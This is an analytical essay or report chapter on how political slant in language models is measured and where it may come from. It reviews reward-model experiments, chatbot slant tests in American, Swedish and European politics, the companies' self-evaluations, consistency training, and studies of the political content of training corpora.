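A less obvious conflict would arise if training a model to be accurate also changed its politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this on reward models, the models that score answers during post-training. They began with three base models from the Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards. They trained each on four separate datasets:

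- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, a set of claims based on facts from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated

This gave twelve combinations, and the researchers trained each several times on different portions of the data. Each reward model learned from pairs of true and false statements to score the true one higher. The researchers also searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the others.

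They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

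The lean varied widely by topic. The table combines the overall lean with each topic's deviation from it, both from the researchers' regression. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns may not share a scale, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on true and false statements | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
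| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

On taxation both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements. On the death penalty only the truth-trained ones did.

### Why training on facts might produce a lean

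The truth-trained models may lean left partly because the facts favour the left on some issues and the models learned to recognize facts. This is plausible for climate change. But if it were the main cause, climate change should show one of the strongest leans, and the lean on labor unions is more than three times as large. Whether unions are good for a country depends on values as well as evidence. A small model is also unlikely to have worked out the economics of collective bargaining from a set of science questions. Fact-checkers could test the explanation by marking every checkable claim in the political statements. If the lean comes from facts, it should disappear in pairs that express only values, such as "Taxes should be lower" and "Taxes should be higher".

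The lean might also come from selection, because a dataset's facts can all be true while the choice of facts favours one side. This is Kelly's bias of representation. A science dataset might contain many facts about pollution and few about the safety of nuclear power, and searching for openly political content would not reveal the imbalance. To test this, researchers could ask conservatives and liberals to compile separate datasets of true and false statements, then train the same base model on each. If the lean depended on who compiled the data, selection would be the likely cause.

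The lean could also come from pretraining. If left-leaning statements in the corpus tend to occur in prose that resembles textbooks and encyclopedias, a model that learns to reward textbook-like answers may also reward those statements, whether or not they are true. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining how politicized some issues are. The lean grows with model size, which fits this explanation because larger models absorb more from their corpus. But it also fits the first explanation, because larger models also learn more facts. Repeating the experiment on the same four datasets, using base models trained on different corpora, would help separate the two explanations.

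The researchers tested whether the models had simply learned a style. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could lean left without learning anything about truth. They trained a crude model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the 4,000 generated facts, so style may well explain the results for that dataset, but the crude model did not match the pattern on the other three. One language model wrote all the political statements and may have made one side's more convincing, so statements written by committed supporters of each side would be a better test.

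The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained for something other than truth. One could train the same base models to prefer, say, polite sentences to rude ones. If they leaned left just as strongly, the lean would have little to do with truth. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political bias than training for something else.

The newer tests by Fisher and colleagues (2025) and Stray and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model can be fairly neutral on value-laden questions without saying anything false. The tests cannot explain the lean in the reward models, because they examined finished answers rather than the effect of training for truth.

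If selection or pretraining is the cause, a developer that trained only for accuracy could still end up with a slanted model. The developer would not have encoded the slant intentionally, but the model would not be one of the "neutral, nonpartisan tools" the order calls for. The developer could try to correct the slant on questions of value, but it would have to leave the model's answers to questions of fact unchanged, and many political questions involve both.

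### A worked example: a carbon tax

Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether the United States should tax carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne. It is settled fact that the planet is warming, mainly because of human emissions, so a chatbot that gave equal space to the opposite view would be balanced but inaccurate. Other relevant facts are uncertain, such as how far the tax would cut emissions, how much it would add to household bills and how much damage an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. A truthful answer gives a range for each and shows where the estimates differ.

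Even perfect forecasts would not settle the matter. Imagine that everyone agrees that a tonne emitted today will cause $1,000 of damage in exactly 100 years. To compare that with a tax paid now, economists discount the later harm at some annual rate r:

present value = 1,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰

At a rate of 1 per cent, the damage is worth about $370 today and a $50 tax looks much too low, while at 5 per cent it is worth about $8 and the same tax looks much too high. The choice of rate is partly factual, because a dollar of damage will hurt people less if they are far richer in a century. But whether harm should count for less merely because it falls on someone not yet born is a question of values, as is whether an American tax should reflect damage in Bangladesh.

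An answer that met both of the order's requirements would state the cause of warming plainly, give ranges for the forecasts and show how any conclusion about the tax depends on the discount rate and on whose losses count. It would annoy people who deny that emissions cause warming and people who think the tax follows from science alone, but their complaints would not show that the model was biased.

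The answer could still mislead by what it leaves out, for example by describing floods in detail without mentioning coal towns. Or the official might have asked only which of two power plants would be cheaper for a military base over 40 years. A paragraph on climate damage could then be a relevant warning that future carbon taxes would change the costs, but a tester could also record it as unsolicited ideological content. McSherry told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and GSA's clause leaves the assessment to the government.

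## Tests of political slant in American and Swedish politics

Two tests of chatbots' politics from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June the Washington Post reported that most leading chatbots gave mainly left-leaning arguments on American issues. In October Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, stood out in a test on Swedish issues. Both tests included two of the same models, which helps to explain the difference.

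### Thirty questions about America

The Post asked six chatbots 30 political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
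| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5, which powers the main free version of ChatGPT, gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini gave both sides 93 per cent of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, leaned left more often than right.

The chatbots had to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of an American ninth-grader, and that is barely enough room for one argument. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions in stages. With the Post's own instructions, the results were similar to the newspaper's. The share of purely left-leaning answers then fell at every stage:

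| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions about style or length | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

The writer counted a question as fringe unless at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. A chatbot that opposes doing so takes a position that most Republicans share. Judging from the percentages, the last step, removing fringe questions, cut the number of answers per model from 150 to 95, and 36 of the 55 discarded GPT-5.5 answers were purely left-leaning. Most of GPT-5.5's remaining one-sidedness therefore came from questions on which few people in one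 of the parties hold the view that the Post assigned to it.

Counting the sides an answer mentions can also miss a slant because, as one reader of the post objected, a chatbot could always mention both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The post's writer had two newer models grade the answers again for their overall leaning. On the questions that remained, 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, though only about 11 per cent were solidly left. Claude's answers were 81 per cent even-handed and 16 per cent centre-left. The Post seems to have been right that the answers leaned left, but to have greatly exaggerated how far.

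### 107 Swedish proposals

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the study that Chalmers announced, tested six models on writing tasks in Swedish, because people more often ask a chatbot to write something than to state its politics. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular voting guides, online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten topics of their own. They combined each of these 107 topics with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a social media post, and worded every request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way. This made 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 in all.

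Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against), with 0 for a balanced text. A model's position on a proposal is its average score over the neutrally worded tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against. It refused three times, and refusals don't count:

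position = (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

The voting guides record the parties' answers as +2, +1, −1 or −2. The researchers measured how far each model was from each party by averaging the gap between them over the 97 proposals. These are the distances for four of the models and four of the eight parties, with the parties running from left to right:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
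|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, but only narrowly. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

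This does not necessarily make the models moderate. A chatbot that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would score 0 throughout. It would be 1 point away from a party that always answers "agree" or "disagree" and 2 points away from a party that always answers "completely agree" or "completely disagree". It would therefore seem closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, whatever that party stood for. Every distance in the study falls between 1 and 2, so a model with no positions could have produced similar figures.

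The models also tended to write in favour of whatever the prompt proposed. The researchers' examples of neutral prompts include a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a favourable answer. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive demand and the second a conservative one. A model that supports proposals from both sides will end up somewhere in the middle.

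Grok is equally far from the parties that lead the two blocs, so by that measure it looks as centrist as the other models, but it differs from them on particular proposals. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It was also much more favourable than the others to repealing the Gender Recognition Act and to life sentences for teenagers. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

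### Why the two tests disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 took both tests. DeepSeek gave purely left-leaning answers to 70 per cent of the Post's questions but came out in the middle of Swedish politics, so a change of model can't explain the difference in its results. The other companies' models had different names in the two tests and were probably different versions, which may explain some of the contrast.

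A model's measured slant depends on the task. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one, where it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words, and the LessWrong writer's rerun shows that a 30-word limit makes a large difference.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. The Post counted one-sided answers, while Bruinsma and colleagues averaged distances over many issues, so a left-wing text about taxes and a right-wing text about prisons can offset each other. DeepSeek's texts were mostly one-sided on 38 Swedish issues, but their proposals came from both left and right, so DeepSeek did not end up much closer to either side.

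Whether an answer counts as left-leaning also depends on which country's politics it is judged against. GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers included support for single-payer health care, in which the state pays everyone's medical bills. That is a left-wing position in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries accept something like it. Röttger and colleagues' *IssueBench* (2026), which supplied the templates for the Swedish writing tasks, offers evidence that the country matters. On a set of American issues, all ten of the models it covers were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republicans. The comparison with the Swedish study is imperfect, because *IssueBench* used English prompts and compared models with voters, whereas the Swedish study compared them with parties. To isolate the effect of the country, researchers could have Swedes and Americans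 rate the same texts.

Grok's results in the two tests are consistent on one subject, transgender rights. It took a purely right-leaning position on them in the Post's test and was the most conservative model on legal gender in the Swedish test. This finding is more useful than either test's overall label because the tests differed in country, task and scoring.

### What Americans of both parties see

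Another way to measure slant is to ask readers which way the models' answers lean. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgements.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. When everyone's ratings were averaged, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. One answer that people rated as left-leaning, from a model by the Chinese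 company Alibaba, argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty because executions allow no second chance. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

The researchers repeated the survey with newer models in late summer 2025, and Grok seemed the furthest left. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that political bias "is in the eye of the beholder", the phrase LeCun used. His data only partly support this. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models. If people simply judged answers by their own politics, as Kelly's account of bias implies, Democrats should have found those models neutral. Their rating is better evidence of slant than the same rating from Republicans, because Democrats had no partisan reason to give it.

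But this agreement is evidence only of where an answer falls in American politics, and Swedes might put the same answer in the centre. People can also see a slant without objecting to it. For example, a Democrat can recognize an argument against the death penalty as left-leaning and still think it correct.

People in both parties could also mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involve disagreements over values, which facts can't resolve. Their argument is convincing for the death penalty but less so for school vouchers, because whether vouchers improve children's results is partly a factual question.

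The slant was also fairly easy to reduce. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem significantly less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. The models used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people thought the answers were better. A company can evidently change much of what users see without retraining the model, whatever in the training data caused the slant.

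### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade themselves

OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", as it puts it in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five kinds of bias that the company looks for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
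- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from liberal to conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than its earlier models. The Decoder says that the remaining bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged prompts, and that strongly liberal prompts produced more of it than strongly conservative ones.

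This scale measures how biased an answer is, but not in which direction. A model could cut its score by 30 per cent and still lean left in all the bias that remained. A model also scores worse for offering political opinions, even if they support each side equally often, so the scale is a stricter standard than balance.

Anthropic tests for what it calls even-handedness by pairing requests from opposite sides of a dispute, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checking whether the model helps equally with both. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company checked its grades by having GPT-5 grade responses to 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude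 graded such pairs more strictly, and rightly so, because a model that writes a persuasive essay for one side and a courteous paragraph for the other has not treated them equally.

Hall objects to both companies grading their own models. A model used as a grader may fail to detect a slant it shares, and in his research the models' ratings often differed from those of Americans. The Swedish study has a similar problem, because a Google model scored the texts, including those by Google's Gemini, and the researchers had not finished checking its scores against human judgements when they published. The LessWrong writer also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to grade those companies' older models, but checked samples by hand.

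### Training for consistency

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) test for the unequal treatment of like cases, which Kelly considers typical of bias. They argue that a model may take strong positions as long as it handles matching requests the same way. In their leading example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more guarded criticism of particular laws and movements.

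The test pairs topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asks for both praise and criticism of each. A judge model scores sentiment consistency by comparing the two answers for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats added for one side only. A second score, helpfulness consistency, rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. A model that hedges about everything does well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that writes uncritical propaganda for anybody does the reverse.

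The second score's name is slightly misleading. The score averages how helpful the answers are, so a model that refused both sides equally would score badly despite being perfectly consistent. The researchers evidently think a model should help people argue a political case, which is a defensible preference but separate from consistency.

As with a reward model in post-training, another model scores the answers, and its scores act as a reward. For each topic in the part aimed at rhetoric, the researchers first generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. A judge model then places each new answer between the two, on a scale from 1 for the left to 5 for the right, and also scores how helpful it is:

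reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness)

The reward for balance is highest at a score of 3 and falls towards either end of the scale. The researchers multiply it by the reward for helpfulness, so a useless answer earns zero. If they added the two rewards, the model could score well by writing nothing of substance, because an empty answer is perfectly balanced. On a second set of prompts, they reward only helpfulness, so that the model learns to answer political requests directly.

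They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 500 prompts of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
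| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers to the Post, so its score here shows that a chatbot can be balanced when answering open questions and still write a warmer speech for one side than for the other. The ranking of the two Grok models shows that newer versions are not necessarily more even-handed.

The gains are large for so little training, but the method still requires choosing a standard. The highest reward goes to the point halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote, so if one answer is more extreme than the other, the midpoint leans toward that side. Someone also has to decide which topics match. For example, a person who thinks Muslims in America face hostility that Christians don't may see good reason to take more care in criticizing Islam than Christianity.

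### Questionnaires and parliamentary votes

Many earlier claims that chatbots lean left come from the Political Compass, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements. It places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the quiz in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each setup. Most models came out left-leaning and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted with the instructions, the language and the answer format. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering also changed the result.

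The quiz itself also has faults. The researchers submitted hundreds of sets of answers to the website and worked out from the results how it calculates scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score, so each economic answer counts for more. Each axis runs from −10 to +10, and random answers would typically produce an economic score about 2 points from the centre, in either direction. A single attempt could therefore make a model with no consistent views look mildly socialist or mildly free-market. Over many attempts, the same model's average score would be exactly in the centre, making it look like a moderate.

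Researchers in Denmark asked several chatbots to take a position on statements from Danish candidate tests, which resemble the Swedish voting guides. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), sounds very different from the one by Chalmers. Some of the models were different, but so was the task, and a chatbot that has to take a position cannot give the balanced answer it might have written in an essay.

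Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, replaced quiz statements with motions that real parliaments had voted on. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed each motion's introduction, which often contains persuasive language, and told the model to vote for or against the rest, or, on Spanish motions, to abstain if it chose. They then used the parties' votes and political scientists' ratings of those parties to place a given voting record on an economic and a cultural scale.

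The models were mostly in the centre or on the centre-left, well away from the conservative right, even when the researchers reworded the prompts. In the Netherlands, though, the models were close to progressive parties only on economics. On cultural questions they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties. A single left-right score would not have shown this difference.

Thousands of real motions are harder to cherry-pick than a few dozen quiz statements. But votes don't always reflect beliefs, since a party may oppose a motion it likes to keep a coalition together. Forcing a model to choose also creates the same problem with agreeable models as in the Swedish study, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions.

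The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and some may have had information about these votes in their training data. Testing current models on motions newer than their training data would address both problems, and parliaments produce new motions every week they sit.

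## Three training corpora with similar political content

Tests of chatbots can show that their answers lean one way, but not why. One possible cause is the training corpus. If most of its text about an issue takes one side, a model trained to predict that text will tend to give answers on the same side.

### How proportions become answers

Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages on some question in a corpus take view A and 30 per cent take view B. Whenever the model meets one of these passages in training, it incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the view that turned up. If it always gives view A a probability of q, the average penalty is:

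average penalty = −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave view A a probability of 0.9 would have an average penalty of 0.76, because the passages taking view B would incur large penalties. Training therefore pushes an idealised model towards the proportions in its corpus.

The way a chatbot picks its answers can exaggerate those proportions. Developers set a "temperature", T, which controls how often the system picks less likely text. With only two possible answers, the chance of getting view A is:

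P(A) = q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the more likely answer even more likely. The table compares this corpus with a second one, in which 65 per cent of the passages express view A.

| How the system picks an answer | Chance of view A, 70% corpus | Chance of view A, 65% corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
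| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 1 | 1 |

If two systems always give the likeliest answer, users cannot tell their corpora apart when both corpora favour the same answer. But the same rule can also exaggerate a trivial difference, because if 51 per cent of one corpus supports a position and 49 per cent of the other does, the systems would give opposite answers every time.

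Real chatbots build their answers a word or part of a word at a time, and post-training changes the probabilities, so nobody could predict ChatGPT's opinions by counting passages. The wording of a prompt also affects which passages are relevant. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The base model continued in the voice of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when it was given the words "The Heritage Foundation promotes". It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, and a few words can be enough to determine which one it imitates.

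### Facts, conventions and prejudices

A model may learn the proportions in its corpus even when one of the views is false. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got only 49 per cent, about its share of the corpus.

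The experiment used tiny models in an artificial setting, and one differently built false rule did a little worse than the correct one. A large model can also compare a popular myth with much other text from its training data. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can learn a mistake many people repeat in the same form the same way it learns a popular opinion.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, makes a more general argument using three statements that are statistically true in the United States: nurses are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition. The other two happen to be true. Using the second to guess who is a nurse does no harm, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be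 a nurse than a man in a suit. In the training text, all three are patterns in which words occur together, and Resnik argues that a model trained only to predict text has no basis for telling them apart. By the same reasoning, a 70 per cent majority for view A does not show whether A is well supported, conventional among people who write online, or a prejudice.

One objection is that people also write about these distinctions. The corpus contains many complaints about men who assume every woman in a hospital is a nurse, and a model has to learn when such complaints are likely. Modern chatbots can also explain the difference. Resnik replies that the underlying association can still affect a model's other answers, even if it explains the difference well. He cites research in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but were prejudiced against African American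 dialect. He concedes that he has no proof that models lack the distinction, but even if they have it, pretraining does not reward them for acting on it, because a common prejudice is as useful for predicting text as a common truth.

### What the corpora contain

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, since revised) looks for political content in the published training data of three models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Many open models share large datasets, so the researchers picked three whose corpora overlap as little as possible. The corpora may still contain some of the same pages, since all three draw on the public web.

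OLMo 3's main corpus alone takes up about 4 terabytes, so the researchers drew random samples. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as text that was not in English. The samples contained about 474,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and between 175,000 and 194,000 from each of the other pretraining datasets. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

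| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Instruction examples | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
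| Preference comparisons | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

About 19 in 20 pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, and the models leaned left. Those models started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, so they may have picked up the lean from that data. The document counts offer some support for this explanation.

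Ceron and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to record whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. The percentages below come from their counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, excluding documents that took no position.

| Policy | Support in RefinedWeb | Support in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 76% | 75% |
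| A larger welfare state | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 59% |
| Restricting migration | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | 43% | 42% |
| Cutting public spending and debt | 29% | 27% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 26% | 27% |

An idealised model that always gave the majority view in its training data would give the same answers on all eight policies whichever of the two corpora it learned from. The majorities on migration are narrow, though, so a modest number of wrong labels could reverse that answer. OLMo 3's corpora fall on the same side of every issue but differ more in strength, particularly on free markets and foreign policy. Across the four pretraining datasets, the average correlation between stances was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they varied from issue to issue in exactly the same pattern.

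### Are the labels reliable?

The researchers compared the two models' left-right labels with human labels. On news articles, the models together identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, often labelling the rest neutral. On web documents, they identified 89 per cent of the right-leaning texts and 81 per cent of the left-leaning ones. Language models that lean left may label left-leaning text as neutral, as Hall warned about models that grade other models. If so, the true skew is larger than the table shows.

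Labelling neutral documents as left or right could be a more serious error, because so few documents are political. If the models did this to just 2 per cent of the neutral documents in Dolma 3, the mistakes would make up about a third of the documents labelled left or right. The check on the left-right labels could not measure this error because the human-labelled web documents it used included no neutral ones. Nobody knows whether such mistakes would favour the left or the right.

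As a further check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of the matched documents. But the study classed 74 of its 94 outlets as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of articles from each outlet would be 79 per cent left-leaning. The check confirms that popular American news sites contribute to the skew, but it is weak evidence that the corpora over-represent the left-leaning ones.

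The standard for "left-leaning" is also American. The instructions to the labelling models define it as a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints, so a British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service could count as left-leaning. The labels also mix facts with values, as when an article correctly explains why the planet is warming and then calls for lower emissions.

Even a perfect count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would not show what the ratio should be. Ceron and colleagues use the word "stances" rather than "bias" because people often assume a bias needs correcting. They want developers to document what their corpora contain, but they do not call for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

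### From the data to the models

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 ways, including negated and reversed versions, and sampled 30 answers each time. They then correlated each model's stances on the eight policies with those in its training data. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was already 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training, and for Falcon 2 it was 0.88. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

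These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Supporting four of the eight policies counts as left-wing and supporting the other four counts as right-wing, so any model that leans left will tend to match any corpus that leans left. A model that fully supported the four left-wing policies and fully opposed the four right-wing ones, regardless of how the text divided on each, would have a correlation of 0.91 with the stances in RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. A stricter test would be to score the stance on each policy by how far left it is, then check whether models lean furthest left on the issues where their corpora do.

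The study also cannot show which corpus a model learned from. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon 2 must match the Pile almost exactly as well as it matches RefinedWeb, its own training data. The three corpora were suitable for testing whether separate collections of text have similar politics, but researchers need corpora whose politics differ to test whether a model follows its corpus.

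Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause. The average of 0.88 also comes from only seven pairs of models and datasets, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. These limits don't make it unlikely that training data affect a model's stances, since a model has to learn its associations from something. But the study cannot show how much a model's political stances would shift if its developers changed the mix of training data.

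### Pretraining or post-training?

Post-training might matter more than pretraining because it comes last and directly trains how the model answers. OLMo 3's post-training data contain a smaller share of political documents than its pretraining data, but those documents are much more lopsided. Some common topics in the instruction examples feature words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful". Part of the skew may therefore come from examples that teach the model to answer offensive requests politely, which many conservatives would also want.

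The skew in the preference comparisons is harder to interpret, because a model learns from the difference between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. Such data push the model left only if the preferred answers are further left than the rejected ones.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran the controlled experiment that Ceron and colleagues' study lacks, though only for post-training. They trained the same Llama and Qwen base models on two sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked the models' stances on questions such as whether to stop immigration. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent in Alpaca supported the position in question. On immigration, WildChat raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point and the share of supportive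 answers by 15 points. The base model was the same, so the examples must have caused the difference. Most of the change with WildChat came in the first tenth of training.

Later training on people's preferences changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common training method changed the model's stances substantially.

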